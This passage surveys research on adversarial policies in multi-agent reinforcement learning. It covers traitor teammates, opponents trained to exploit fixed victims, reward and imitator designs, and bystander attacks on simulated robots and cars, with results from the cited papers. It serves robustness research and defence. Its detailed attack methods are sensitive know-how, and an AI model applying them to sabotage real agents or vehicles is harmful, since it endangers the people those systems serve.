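Sun and Wang's attacker may overwrite the same agents' actions any number of times. If it does so at every step, the agents' original policies have no effect and the attacker is in practice controlling them with its own policy, which for the rest of the team is the same as having hostile agents among them.

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested robustness to attacks on actions by taking over one unit in a SMAC team and training it as a "traitor" that was rewarded when its teammates suffered damage or died. The teammates' policies stayed fixed, and the traitor could see only what its own unit observed. Teams that had won at least 96 per cent of their games won none under attack, except for one that won two out of 32 (6.25 per cent). Guo and colleagues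 call the method both an attack on actions and an adversarial policy.

Other papers also combine the two categories. Ma and colleagues, whose attacker controls an opposing team, describe an adversarial policy as "a form of action manipulation attack" because the attacker controls the adversary's actions. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses hostile opponents in two-player games under attacks on actions. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), by contrast, treats altered observations, altered actions and hostile opponents as separate lines of research.

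How attacks are categorized affects the argument about whether they are realistic. Chen and colleagues object that attackers rarely have permission to control a target agent's actions. This is a fair objection to Wolfpack and the traitor, which both require control of a team member. It doesn't apply to an attacker who enters its own player in a game and never controls the target's actions.

An attack counts as policy-level here if the attacker controls an entire agent throughout the game and affects the other agents only through the environment. Wolfpack is action-level because its targets follow their own policies for most of the game. Hu and Zhang's attack is also action-level when it changes a few of one unit's actions. The interaction-breaking attack is not policy-level, even when it overwrites one agent's actions at every step, because it also alters the teammates' observations. Sun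 and Wang's model can describe either an action-level or a policy-level attack, depending on how often the attacker intervenes.

Under this rule, using a traitor is a policy-level attack on the remaining teammates. The rule applies regardless of how the attacker gained control of the agent, although that can make a large practical difference. An attacker who wants to turn one of the two robots into a traitor has to break into it first, while an attacker with a third robot only has to get it into the building.

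## Attacks by an opponent trained against a fixed victim

An attacker who joins a two-player game as the victim's opponent controls only that opponent. The attacker needs an adversarial policy for it, which is a policy trained to make one particular victim do badly.

### Turning a game into a single-agent problem

Against a fixed victim, the attacker can treat the victim's policy as one more part of the environment, like friction or gravity. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set out this step in *Adversarial Policies*, the paper that started most of the work on these attacks. Write α for the adversary and ν for the victim. The adversary's transition and reward functions are then:

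T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν) · π_ν(a_ν | s)

R′(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

The sum runs over the victim's possible actions. The first line is the formula for any agent in a Markov game, with the victim's policy in place of π₋ᵢ. Since π_ν is fixed, T_α and R′ are fixed too, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

An attacker who knows every rule of the game still can't write out T_α, because T_α depends on π_ν. But reinforcement learning requires only samples, and every step of play against the victim supplies one. The adversary acts, the victim's network responds, and the environment returns the next state and a reward. The attacker can therefore train without the victim's weights, as long as it can play against the victim (or an exact copy) often enough. Gleave and colleagues assume it can do so without limit.

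The formulas also assume that the victim reacts only to the current state. Some victims remember earlier steps, and this memory becomes part of the state but is hidden from the adversary. This makes the problem harder, but it is still a single-agent problem.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Suppose a victim plays rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

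| Attacker's move | Rounds won (%) | Rounds lost (%) | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20 | 30 | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Scissors | 30 | 50 | −0.2 |

The best adversarial policy is to play paper every time, which earns 0.3 a round. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can find this policy by counting the victim's moves. After 100 rounds, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the counts will favour paper. The method is the same however the victim chooses its moves.

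If the victim changes its policy, the attacker has to start again. If this victim swapped its percentages for rock and scissors, always playing paper would lose 0.3 a round on average. *Imitating Opponent to Win* gives the extreme case, in which paper wins every round against a victim that always plays rock and none once the victim switches to scissors.

The only victim an attacker cannot exploit is one that plays each move a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium policy. Every reply to it earns 0 on average. In a zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent earns against it than against an equilibrium policy. The victim in the table has an exploitability of 0.3.

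Nobody can calculate this number for two robots with dozens of joints. But training an adversary gives a lower bound on it, because the best possible opponent does at least as well as the trained one. A failed attack doesn't show that the victim is safe, since a better adversary may exist.

### Opponents that win without standing up

Gleave and colleagues tried the method on four games in the MuJoCo simulator, using victims that a team at OpenAI had trained and published. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, two robots try to topple each other in a ring, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

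The victims had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It started with random weights and used PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

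In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker won 47 per cent of its games, while the adversary won 86 per cent in the best of five training runs. The adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there with its limbs contorted, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes similar behaviour in Kick and Defend, where the goalkeeper lies down and wiggles its legs while the striker stumbles sideways, waves an arm and falls.

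Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost simply because they had never met an opponent that was lying on the floor. They had the victims play against an opponent that moved at random and a lifeless one that didn't use its joints. In You Shall Not Pass and the Sumo games, both opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time. In Kick and Defend they won between 30 and 50 per cent, but there the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. So most victims could cope with a strange opponent and lost only to a particular kind of strange behaviour.

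Activity inside the victims' networks is consistent with this. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to that activity during games against a normal opponent, then measured how improbable the activity was in games against other opponents. The adversary caused the most improbable activity, but the random opponent came close. The random opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend, so unfamiliarity may be necessary for the attack but clearly isn't enough.

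Nobody knows exactly why the victims fall. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave guessed that self-play teaches a victim to rely on any cue that helps against its usual opponent. A kicker might learn that the direction a goalkeeper is facing predicts which way it will dive, and so learn to step the other way. A goalkeeper that exaggerates the cue with an impossible-looking pose could then trigger a step so large that the kicker loses its balance.

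### Hiding the adversary from its victim

A blocker could in principle win by getting in the runner's way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner with the same network as the normal one, but replaced the opponent's position in its observation with a fixed value from a typical start of the game. They left the adversary unchanged.

| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner (%) | Games won against the masked runner (%) |
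|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 | 78 |
| Adversary | 86 | 1 |

Because it couldn't see its opponent, the masked runner did worse than an unmasked one against a normal blocker, but it won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary. The adversary therefore harmed the unmasked runner through what that runner observed, and did almost nothing to it physically.

This makes the attack look like an observation-level attack, and Filan asked Gleave how it differs from one. Gleave answered that the adversary can produce only observations that the physics and the rules allow. Its limbs can't pass through each other, its joints have limits, and a goalkeeper that leaves its area loses. The attacker also can't write to the runner's observations directly. They are all accurate, and the attacker influences them only by moving its own robot. But no perturbation budget limits how far they can move from their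 usual values.

The masked runner isn't safe in general. The adversary in this test had trained against an unmasked runner. An adversary trained against the masked runner would probably learn to stand up and block, since the normal blocker already beats that runner 78 per cent of the time.

The trained runner would have done far better against this adversary with less information, whereas an ideal reasoner never does worse with more, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

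### Where the attack was weak

The attack was much less effective in Sumo Humans, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two, less than the best normal opponents did.

Even these figures depend on a change to the rules. In the original game, the result is a draw if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the player that fell, so that an adversary could win without contact. Under the original rule, some of the adversary's wins would probably have been draws.

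In Sumo Ants, the adversary rarely won. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an ant adversary controls less of what the victim observes. Its joint positions take up 15 numbers in the victim's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid. This agrees with research on image classifiers, which are easier to fool when their inputs are larger. But ants also have four legs and a low centre of gravity, so they are harder to topple by any method. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

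In the two games with the best results, the adversary only had to make its victim malfunction, because a blocker wins if the runner fails to arrive and a goalkeeper wins if the kicker fails to score. Gleave and colleagues gave the adversary the goalkeeper's role because it worked better in early trials. An adversarial kicker would have to disrupt the goalkeeper and then get the ball into the net, which Gleave expected to be much harder to learn. The success rate in You Shall Not Pass is probably a poor guide to applications where the attacker also has to accomplish something.

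### Why self-play misses these opponents

A game is transitive if one can rank its policies so that each beats all those below it. Penalty shoot-outs between people are close to transitive, because professionals reliably beat amateurs. The four robots in the table can't be ranked this way, because the adversary beats the normal runner (86 per cent), the normal runner beats the normal blocker (53 per cent), the normal blocker beats the masked runner (78 per cent), and the masked runner beats the adversary (99 per cent).

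Self-play depends on transitivity, as Gleave (2020) explains in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. It assumes that a policy that has learned to beat its latest opponent has become better in general. In a non-transitive game, the policy may have become worse against opponents it no longer meets or never met.

Each stage of self-play is also short. A player might train for 100,000 steps before its opponent changes, whereas the adversary trained against one victim for 20 million steps, long enough to come fairly close to the best possible reply. The starting point also seems to matter. When Gleave and colleagues started from a normal opponent instead of a network with random weights, the opponent didn't improve. The normal players had apparently reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes bring no gain although a completely different policy would. Two players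 that train only against each other can also share a blind spot, which neither learns to fix if the other never exploits it.

In You Shall Not Pass, a different policy raised the blocker's win rate by 39 percentage points, which is direct evidence that self-play had not reached a Nash equilibrium. The OpenAI team had missed this weakness in its usual tests, and even when it pushed one of the robots with random forces. Retraining the runner against the adversary did not remove the weakness permanently, because the same method then produced a new adversary.

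These robots were good for their time but far from unbeatable, and Gleave told Filan it was an open question whether the attack would work on a truly strong program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later extended the attack to Go.

### Rewarding the adversary for the victim's losses

In a zero-sum game, an adversary that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's, but many games aren't zero-sum. In the original Sumo games, both players lose 1,000 points for a draw. In StarCraft II, developers often give learning agents extra points for gathering resources, and an adversary can earn these points without harming the victim.

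Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind the traitor experiment, therefore changed the objective. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, they train the adversary to maximise

J = V_α − V_ν

where V_α is the adversary's expected return and V_ν is the victim's. Sumo illustrates the difference this makes:

| Result for the adversary | Its own reward | Its own reward minus the victim's |
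|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Draw | −1,000 | 0 |
| Loss | −1,000 | −2,000 |

The new objective gives the adversary a reason to prefer a draw to a loss, which it lacks when it considers only its own reward. In Sumo Ants, where it could rarely win, the adversary learned to jump out of the ring before touching its opponent, which counts as a draw. It avoided defeat in about 88 per cent of games. Masking the victim made no difference, because the adversary was exploiting a rule rather than the victim's perception. The tactic worked almost as well on another opponent that the adversary had never trained against.

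The new objective requires the attacker to know the victim's reward at every step, which Gleave and colleagues' method doesn't require once the adversary has its own win-or-lose reward. Guo and colleagues consider access to the victim's reward realistic because every player can see who won and, in their view, statistics such as the number of units killed. The attacker doesn't need the victim's observations, because a fixed victim's expected return depends only on what the adversary does. A second network can therefore learn to estimate V_ν from the adversary's observations. The training algorithm limits the size of each update to try to keep J from falling between updates. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as with the older method. Without the limit on V_ν's part of the update, the attack did worse in all five games Guo and colleagues tested.

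The victim in each robot game was the one that had been most resistant to the older attack. Over six training runs, the new method raised the adversary's win rate by an average of 8.2 percentage points in Kick and Defend, 14.6 in Sumo Humans and 24.1 in You Shall Not Pass. The largest gain, 56.9 points, was in StarCraft II, where two agents each build a base and an army on a small map. The average win rate there peaked at 98 per cent with the new method and 31 per cent with the old one.

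The StarCraft result comes more from the choice of reward than from the new algorithm. Guo and colleagues had trained the older method on the game's full reward, including points for resources and kills. When they removed those points and rewarded only the final result, as Gleave and colleagues had done from the start, both methods won 98 per cent of their games. The new objective does make it safe to use the extra points, which cut training from about 1.6 million iterations to about 0.8 million.

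In StarCraft, an adversary trained only to reduce the victim's reward, by minimising V_ν, didn't win or draw a single game. The two players start in opposite corners of the map, and by the time the adversary found the victim, the victim had an army and the adversary had none. In the Sumo games, where the players meet at once, the same objective was about as effective as the combined objective at keeping the victim from winning.

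Guo and colleagues also repeated the masking test, and the results suggest that the adversaries won in quite different ways. Masking raised the share of games that the victim won or drew from 26 to 98 per cent in You Shall Not Pass, but only from 2 to 24 per cent in StarCraft. The StarCraft adversary apparently won mostly by playing well, so an adversarial policy needn't look strange or confuse its victim. Training against this one victim may still have helped by influencing which skills the adversary learned.

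Switching between policies doesn't necessarily make a victim safer. Guo and colleagues tested a kicker that chose at random between two trained policies before each game, and their adversary still reached a win rate of 80 per cent. The odds of the kicker's choice never changed, so the attacker still had a fixed target, as it does with the rock-paper-scissors player.

### Predicting the victim's next move

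*Imitating Opponent to Win* keeps the objective of Guo and colleagues and gives the adversary more information. While the adversary trains, another network, the imitator, learns to copy the victim. It does this by trying to fool a third network, which has to tell the victim's recorded behaviour from the imitator's. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's next action, ã_ν, and the adversary chooses its own action with that prediction in hand:

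a_α ~ π_α(· | s, ã_ν)

In a second version, the imitator is also trained to lower the adversary's return, so that it becomes a somewhat stronger player than the victim it copies. This is meant to make up for having few recorded games at the start of training.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games that each type of opponent won against the same victims. "Own reward" is the method of Gleave and colleagues, and "difference" is that of Guo and colleagues.

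| Game | Normal opponent | Own reward | Difference | Difference, with imitator | Difference, with stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans, the game in which the adversary has to stay on its feet against an advancing opponent. It helped a little in Kick and Defend and not at all in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, win rates were low but draws were common, and each of the last three adversaries won or drew about 80 per cent of its games.

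The oldest method won only 56 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass here, compared with 86 per cent in the original experiment. Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries, which may explain part of the gap. The reward could explain more of it. According to Guo and colleagues, the game normally gives a blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner and staying upright, but 0 if the blocker has fallen. An adversary trained on that reward has much less reason to lie down than one that gets full credit for any win. Whatever the cause of the gap, it is safer to compare win rates within one paper than between papers.

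*Imitating Opponent to Win* also reverses the masking test by hiding the victim from the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate dropped from 38 to 1 per cent, but the own-reward adversary's dropped only from 56 to 48, so its behaviour evidently depends very little on what the runner is doing. In Sumo Humans, the difference method fell from 36 to 1 per cent, while the version with the imitator fell only from 73 to 69. The imitator still receives the current state, including the victim's part of it, and passes its prediction to the adversary, so this result doesn't show that the adversary can win without information about the victim.

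The imitator therefore requires read access. The attacker must record the victim's actions and the states in which the victim chose them, and must be able to feed the imitator the current state during play. This is easy in a simulator. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and lets the attacker see the victim's own observations. Its method adapts the adversary's reward during training and concentrates on critical states, where one bad action by the victim disproportionately affects the result. In both cases, the attacker changes only its own agent's behaviour.

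### When the other player is a partner

Gleave and colleagues deliberately kept to zero-sum games. In a collaborative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, because no way of driving protects a car from a driver determined to ram it. The same is true of the two robots that have to meet at a door. If an attacker controls one of them and keeps it away from both doors, the return is 0 whatever the other robot does, so the attack reveals no flaw in the victim's policy.

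*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) ran into this problem in a coin-collecting game, where a standard adversarial policy reduced every victim's reward to zero by not collecting any coins. The paper therefore requires the adversary to be "rational", meaning that its behaviour must be the best response to some possible partner, even if not to this victim. In the cooking game Overcooked, a policy that earned 240 points with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with a rational adversary. This drop shows a weakness in the victim, since a well-meaning partner with different habits could behave in the same way. An attacker who only wants the team to fail does not need the restriction.

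## Adversarial policies against teams of agents

The attacker's agent can join the victims' team, play against it, or act as a neutral party, such as another car on the road. In each role, the attacker can treat victims whose policies are fixed as part of the environment, as in a two-player game.

Attacking a team poses difficulties that attacking a single opponent doesn't. The victims react to one another as well as to the adversary, so it is hard to tell which changes in their behaviour the adversary caused. One victim's mistake may do no harm if its teammates make up for it. The adversary may also see only some of the victims at any moment.

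### A hostile team member

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed for the first two difficulties. Minority influence is a social psychology term for a few people swaying a majority. In Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), the attacker controls one member of a cooperative team but can't choose which one. It doesn't know the victims' weights or rewards and can't alter their observations. It sees the full state and every agent's actions while training in a simulator, but only the controlled agent's observations during the attack.

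The attacker first trains a network to predict each victim's next action from the state and all the agents' current actions. The network is trained on records of play, so the attacker needs no access to the victims' networks. The attacker can then use the trained network to estimate how a victim's next action depends on the adversary's current action.

To turn this into a reward, Li and colleagues start from mutual information, the same measure that the interaction-breaking attack drives towards zero. Here it measures how much the adversary's action a_α helps to predict victim i's next action, aᵢ′, given the state s and the victims' current actions a_ν:

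I(a_α ; aᵢ′ | s, a_ν) = H(aᵢ′ | s, a_ν) − H(aᵢ′ | s, a_ν, a_α)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It is 0 bits if the victim is certain to go left and 1 bit if it is equally likely to go left or right. The first term is how unpredictable the victim is to someone who doesn't know what the adversary has just done, and the second is how unpredictable it still is to someone who does.

An adversary that maximised the whole expression would also be rewarded for making the second term small, which means making the victim's action easy to predict from the adversary's. Because the victims' policies are fixed, the easiest way to do this is for the adversary to fit its behaviour to theirs. If it instead always makes a move that leaves a victim equally likely to go left or right, both terms are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, so the adversary earns no reward for confusing its victim.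 Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term.

The first term alone would reward the adversary for making the victims act at random, which isn't necessarily the worst thing they could do. Li and colleagues replace random behaviour with target actions, which a second learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, proposes for each victim at every step. The oracle earns the same reward as the adversary for harming the team. It learns by trial and error which combinations of actions make the whole team fail, and which of those the adversary can bring about. The oracle takes no action in the game, and the attacker discards it after training.

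The adversary's reward at each step is then

r_AMI = r_α + λ · Σ Iᵢ

Here r_α is the ordinary reward for harming the team, the sum runs over the victims, and λ sets the weight of the influence bonus. For discrete actions, Iᵢ is minus the total absolute difference between the victim's predicted action probabilities and the target. If the target is "right" and the network predicts that the victim will go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, Iᵢ is −(0.7 + 0.7) = −1.4. If the adversary changes its behaviour so that the prediction becomes 0.4 and 0.6, Iᵢ rises to −0.8. With λ at 0.1, this increase adds 0.06 to the adversary's reward. With λ at 0, AMI is the same as the method of Gleave and colleagues.

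Li and colleagues tested AMI against MAPPO teams on six SMAC maps and on six tasks in which each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot. They compared it with an adapted observation-level attack and three methods for training adversarial policies in two-player games. AMI did best in 10 of the 12 tasks.

In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the adversary drew some of its teammates off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups and the first group died before the second arrived. The survivors spread their fire over many enemies instead of killing them one at a time. Both failures match the oracle's targets, which were for two of the victims to go north while others went straight to the enemy, and later for three victims to shoot at three different enemies.

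Two further tests support dropping the second term. When Li and colleagues put it back into the reward, the attack weakened on both tasks they tried. On one of them, a simulated running robot, it did worse than Gleave and colleagues' method, which has no influence bonus. Using plain mutual information as the bonus also tended to weaken the attack, more so as λ grew. The targets matter too, since the attack weakened when the adversary merely pushed victims towards random behaviour. How the attacker measured the distance from the target made little difference.

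Li and colleagues also ran the attack on ten small wheeled robots, in what they describe as the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. The robots start at random positions and have to gather in one place. The victims and the adversary trained in simulation and then acted with frozen weights. Li and colleagues ran each attack ten times, and AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than the best competing attack's, a statistically significant difference.

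The score measures the distances between all the robots, including the adversary, so an adversary can raise it just by driving away. This happened under the other attacks, and the nine victims gathered as usual. Only AMI lured a victim away, so it clearly influenced a real robot's behaviour, but the other eight victims still gathered. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and 9 of these are far apart if the adversary leaves alone, compared with 16 if one victim follows it.

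### The lost teammate

A team with a hostile member also loses the work that member would have done. For example, a Marine that lures its teammates away isn't shooting at the enemy. An agent that controls one joint of a running robot can slow the robot down by moving that joint badly, whatever the other agents do.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to AMI, arguing that its experiments don't establish whether the victims failed because the adversary influenced them or because the team was one member short. They report, without giving figures, that making a single member act at random severely raised the failure rate in their own experiments. Lin and colleagues' experiment supports the objection, since their five-unit team lost nearly every game when one unit acted at random.

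Li and colleagues report no control in which the attacked team member was absent, idle or random, so the total damage can't be divided between the adversary's influence on its teammates and the loss of a working member. AMI's lead over the other attacks must still come from what the adversary did, since every attack took over the same team member. But even that lead may not be all influence, because the reward in SMAC counts the team's losses. In one game the adversary ended by walking up to the enemy to be killed, which presumably earned it reward without misleading any teammate. The traitor in Guo and colleagues' attack also deprived its team of a unit.

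One way to meet the objection is to add the traitor to a complete team. In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) began with six Marines that beat six enemies in nearly every game, and added one, two or three traitors while keeping the original six and their policies unchanged. The traitors were on the same side and couldn't shoot their teammates, but could bump into them and push them out of formation.

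These traitors earned the negative of the team's reward, plus a bonus for moving the victims into unfamiliar positions. To measure unfamiliarity, the attacker trains one network to imitate another, whose weights are random and fixed, on the positions the victims have been in. The imitation error, φ, is small for positions that come up often and large for new ones. The bonus at each step is

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

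A traitor therefore gains reward when the victims' positions become less familiar and loses it when they become more familiar. Over an episode, the discounted gains and losses cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting position. The bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

This study has the controls that AMI's lacks. The original team is the no-traitor control, and Chen and colleagues also tested traitors that stood still or moved at random. A trained traitor lowered the win rate more than either, whether the victims had learned with QMIX, MAPPO or VDN (a simpler relative of QMIX). It bumped into its teammates at the start and then moved back and forth at the edge of their field of view. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference, because the victims had never trained with a seventh Marine of any kind, including the idle and random traitors.

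The evidence is limited to learning curves from five runs, and the curiosity bonus made a clear difference only with two or more traitors. The idle Marine used as a control may also do its team little harm, since it can draw enemy fire that would otherwise hit its teammates. Still, the experiment makes it likely that a trained team member can do harm beyond the loss of its own contribution.

Another way to meet the objection is to leave the team enough working members to succeed. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a study of defences by the group behind AMI, pits four Marines against three enemies, so if one Marine turns hostile, three working Marines still face three enemies. The study includes a control in which one member acts at random, but none in which a member is idle or absent.

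Teams trained by existing methods, including some designed for robustness, were vulnerable to a hostile Marine. In one game, it walked downwards and drew two victims out of the battle, which left the third alone against three enemies. In another, the team had trained on the assumption that any member might turn hostile. The hostile Marine advanced, and two wounded victims retreated as though help were coming, leaving a weaker teammate to die. Li and colleagues then trained a team whose members keep estimating which of their teammates are hostile. Without an attack, this team did about as well as an ordinary MAPPO team. Under attack, its reward came close to 20, the maximum achievable, so the other teams could have avoided most of their losses even with one Marine gone.

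This comparison is the right one for deciding whether an attack has exposed a flaw. Write J(π) for the team's normal return, J(π, α) for its return under attack, and V for the highest return that any set of policies could guarantee with that member hostile. The damage then has two parts:

J(π) − J(π, α) = [J(π) − V] + [V − J(π, α)]

If the team's normal return is already the best possible, the first part is a loss that no training could prevent. Only the second part is evidence of a flaw in the victims' policies. When one of the two robots at the doors turns hostile, J(π) is 1, V is 0 and J(π, α) is 0, so all of the damage is unavoidable. With the four Marines, V was close to the normal return, so nearly all of the damage came from flaws in the victims' policies.

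V does not have to be estimated in rock-paper-scissors, because an equilibrium policy guarantees an average score of 0 against any opponent, and a player that averages less than 0 must therefore have a flaw. The same is true of any symmetric zero-sum game. In a cooperative team, no policy guarantees that the team will do well regardless of what one member does, and V has to be worked out for each task. AMI's experiments show how much harm a hostile member can do, but they do not determine V.

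### An opposing team that sees only part of the game

An attacker who controls the victims' opponents leaves the victims' team intact. Ma and colleagues studied this kind of attack in two simulated chases. The victims are predators that cooperate to catch faster prey, which the attacker controls. The predators' policies are fixed. In the first game, the attacker may fail to observe some predators, either at random or because they are out of range. In the second, a forest hides any agent inside it, and the prey can earn rewards for approaching food.

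Gleave and colleagues' method trains a single policy for all situations. Under partial observation, that policy has to handle three visible predators at one moment and none at the next, and its training may fluctuate or settle on a poor tactic. SUB-PLAY, Ma and colleagues' attack, divides the problem into subgames by the number of victims, here the predators, that a prey can see. With N victims there are N + 1 subgames, one for each count from zero to N. Each subgame has its own policy and its own store of recorded steps to learn from. During the attack, each prey counts the predators it can see and uses the policy for that number.

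The weakness of this division is that some subgames rarely come up. If each victim is visible with probability μ, independently of the others, the share of steps with k visible victims is

C(N, k) · μᵏ · (1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k victims out of N. With three predators and μ at 0.75, a prey sees all three in 42 per cent of steps and none in only 1.6 per cent, so the policy for zero visible predators would have very little to learn from.

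SUB-PLAY therefore copies some recorded steps into the stores of other subgames. Copying is more likely when the receiving store gets few steps of its own and when its subgame has a similar number of visible predators. In this example, the formula gives a step with one visible predator roughly an 80 per cent chance of being copied into the store for no visible predators, and a step with three roughly a 55 per cent chance. The attack also keeps the best version of each policy found during training, because later versions are sometimes worse.

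The table shows the percentage of episodes in which three predators caught the attacker's two prey. In the first column, each predator is hidden from the prey a quarter of the time. In the second, the prey can see only a short distance.

| How the prey behave | Predators hidden at random | Short range | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | 90.0 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| One policy for all situations | 78.2 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
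| Subgames only | 83.0 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| Subgames with shared steps | 61.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Subgames with best versions kept | 73.1 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| Full SUB-PLAY | 57.9 | 56.3 | 48.9 |

Dividing the problem made the attack worse until Ma and colleagues added the other two components. One of these, keeping the best versions, accounts for a good part of the final gain, and the comparison includes no single-policy attack that also does this. Without this component, SUB-PLAY was clearly better than the single policy when predators were hidden at random, but only slightly better in the other two settings.

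Ma and colleagues also combined catches and collisions into one measure of the predators' performance and averaged it over teams of different sizes. SUB-PLAY reduced this measure to 52 per cent of its normal level when predators were hidden at random, 56 per cent when range was limited and 59 per cent in the forest game. These reductions were 32, 27 and 50 per cent larger than the single-policy attack's.

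The prey fled to the edge of the map at top speed and then tried to slip past any predator that came near. In the forest game they neither hid nor went for the food. These simple tactics may explain why the attack still worked when the prey couldn't see the predators at all. In one set of tests with two prey and three predators, the catch rate was 62.6 per cent with full sight and 63.8 per cent with none. Partial observation was evidently less of an obstacle here than the design of SUB-PLAY implies, and a game that requires closer attention to the victims would be a harder test.

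The attack left the victims' team complete, so no predator was absent, idle or random in these experiments. The simplest baseline was prey that moved in a fixed direction until they collided with something, then picked a new direction. If adversarial prey are caught less often than these, that doesn't by itself prove a flaw in the predators, because the game is close to zero-sum but isn't symmetric, and nobody knows how often perfect predators would catch perfect prey that can outrun them.

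A transfer test gives better evidence. Ma and colleagues put the trained prey in front of other predators, which followed hand-written rules. With predators hidden a quarter of the time, these caught the SUB-PLAY prey in 30.7 per cent of episodes and the simple prey in only 26.1 per cent. The adversary was therefore not better at escaping in general. It had learned something that worked on the predators it trained against, which suggests that those predators did have a weakness. (Retraining the predators against the attack did not stop it from working.)

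### A bystander

Peng and colleagues train neutral adversaries. Like the third robot at the doors, these don't compete with the other agents or share their task, but can get in their way. Peng and colleagues have in mind open environments such as public roads, where many parties come and go, and an attacker who might want to make one manufacturer's cars crash to benefit a competitor. They criticise AMI for requiring the attacker to infiltrate the team or hack one of its members.

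A bystander has no score in the victims' game, so it has no ready-made reward to maximise. The attacker doesn't know the victims' rewards either. Peng and colleagues use failures that anyone can see. For a team of cars, these could be a collision, a late arrival or driving against the traffic. The adversary's reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

in which each R measures progress towards one kind of failure, and the attacker sets the weights by hand for each task. The experiments use two general kinds, damage to the victims and delay of their task.

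The bystander also sees only part of the environment, so it often can't tell whether a particular step brought the victims closer to failure. Peng and colleagues assume that it does learn how the task ended. They train an LSTM, a network with a memory for earlier inputs, to estimate a reward r̂ₜ for every step from the adversary's own observations, by minimising

(R_end − Σ r̂ₜ)²

R_end is large if the victims failed and 0 if they succeeded. The estimates for an episode must therefore add up to its result. Over many episodes, the network can learn which kinds of steps tend to come before a failure, and the adversary gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end.

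The tests used StarCraft and Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. In StarCraft, the neutral units are not allowed to damage the victims directly. The highway and intersection scenarios each have three adversaries and two other cars, with three victim cars on the highway and one at the intersection. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the victims completed.

| Task | No attack | Attack |
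|---|---|---|
| One Marine against one | 100 | 4 |
| One Colossus against 30 Zerglings | 100 | 10 |
| Eight Marines against eight | 95 | 8 |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96 | 0 |
| Highway | 100 | 12 |
| Intersection | 72 | 28 |

More adversaries made the attack stronger in the StarCraft tests, but the attack was weakest at the intersection, where three adversaries faced one victim. The choice of reward mattered greatly in some tasks and not at all in others. With eight Marines, the new reward model lowered the victims' win rate by 80 per cent on average, compared with 20 per cent for the type of reward used in earlier attacks. With six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, a much harder battle, both rewards lowered it by 90 per cent, perhaps because a team that can barely win fails whichever reward the bystander learns from.

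The lost-teammate objection doesn't apply here, because every victim stays on the team and keeps its own policy. Peng and colleagues also trained the StarCraft victims alongside neutral units that moved at random, so the victims had already encountered bystanders. If the games without an attack included the same random units, those games control for the presence of a bystander. The paper reports no separate comparison with idle or absent bystanders.

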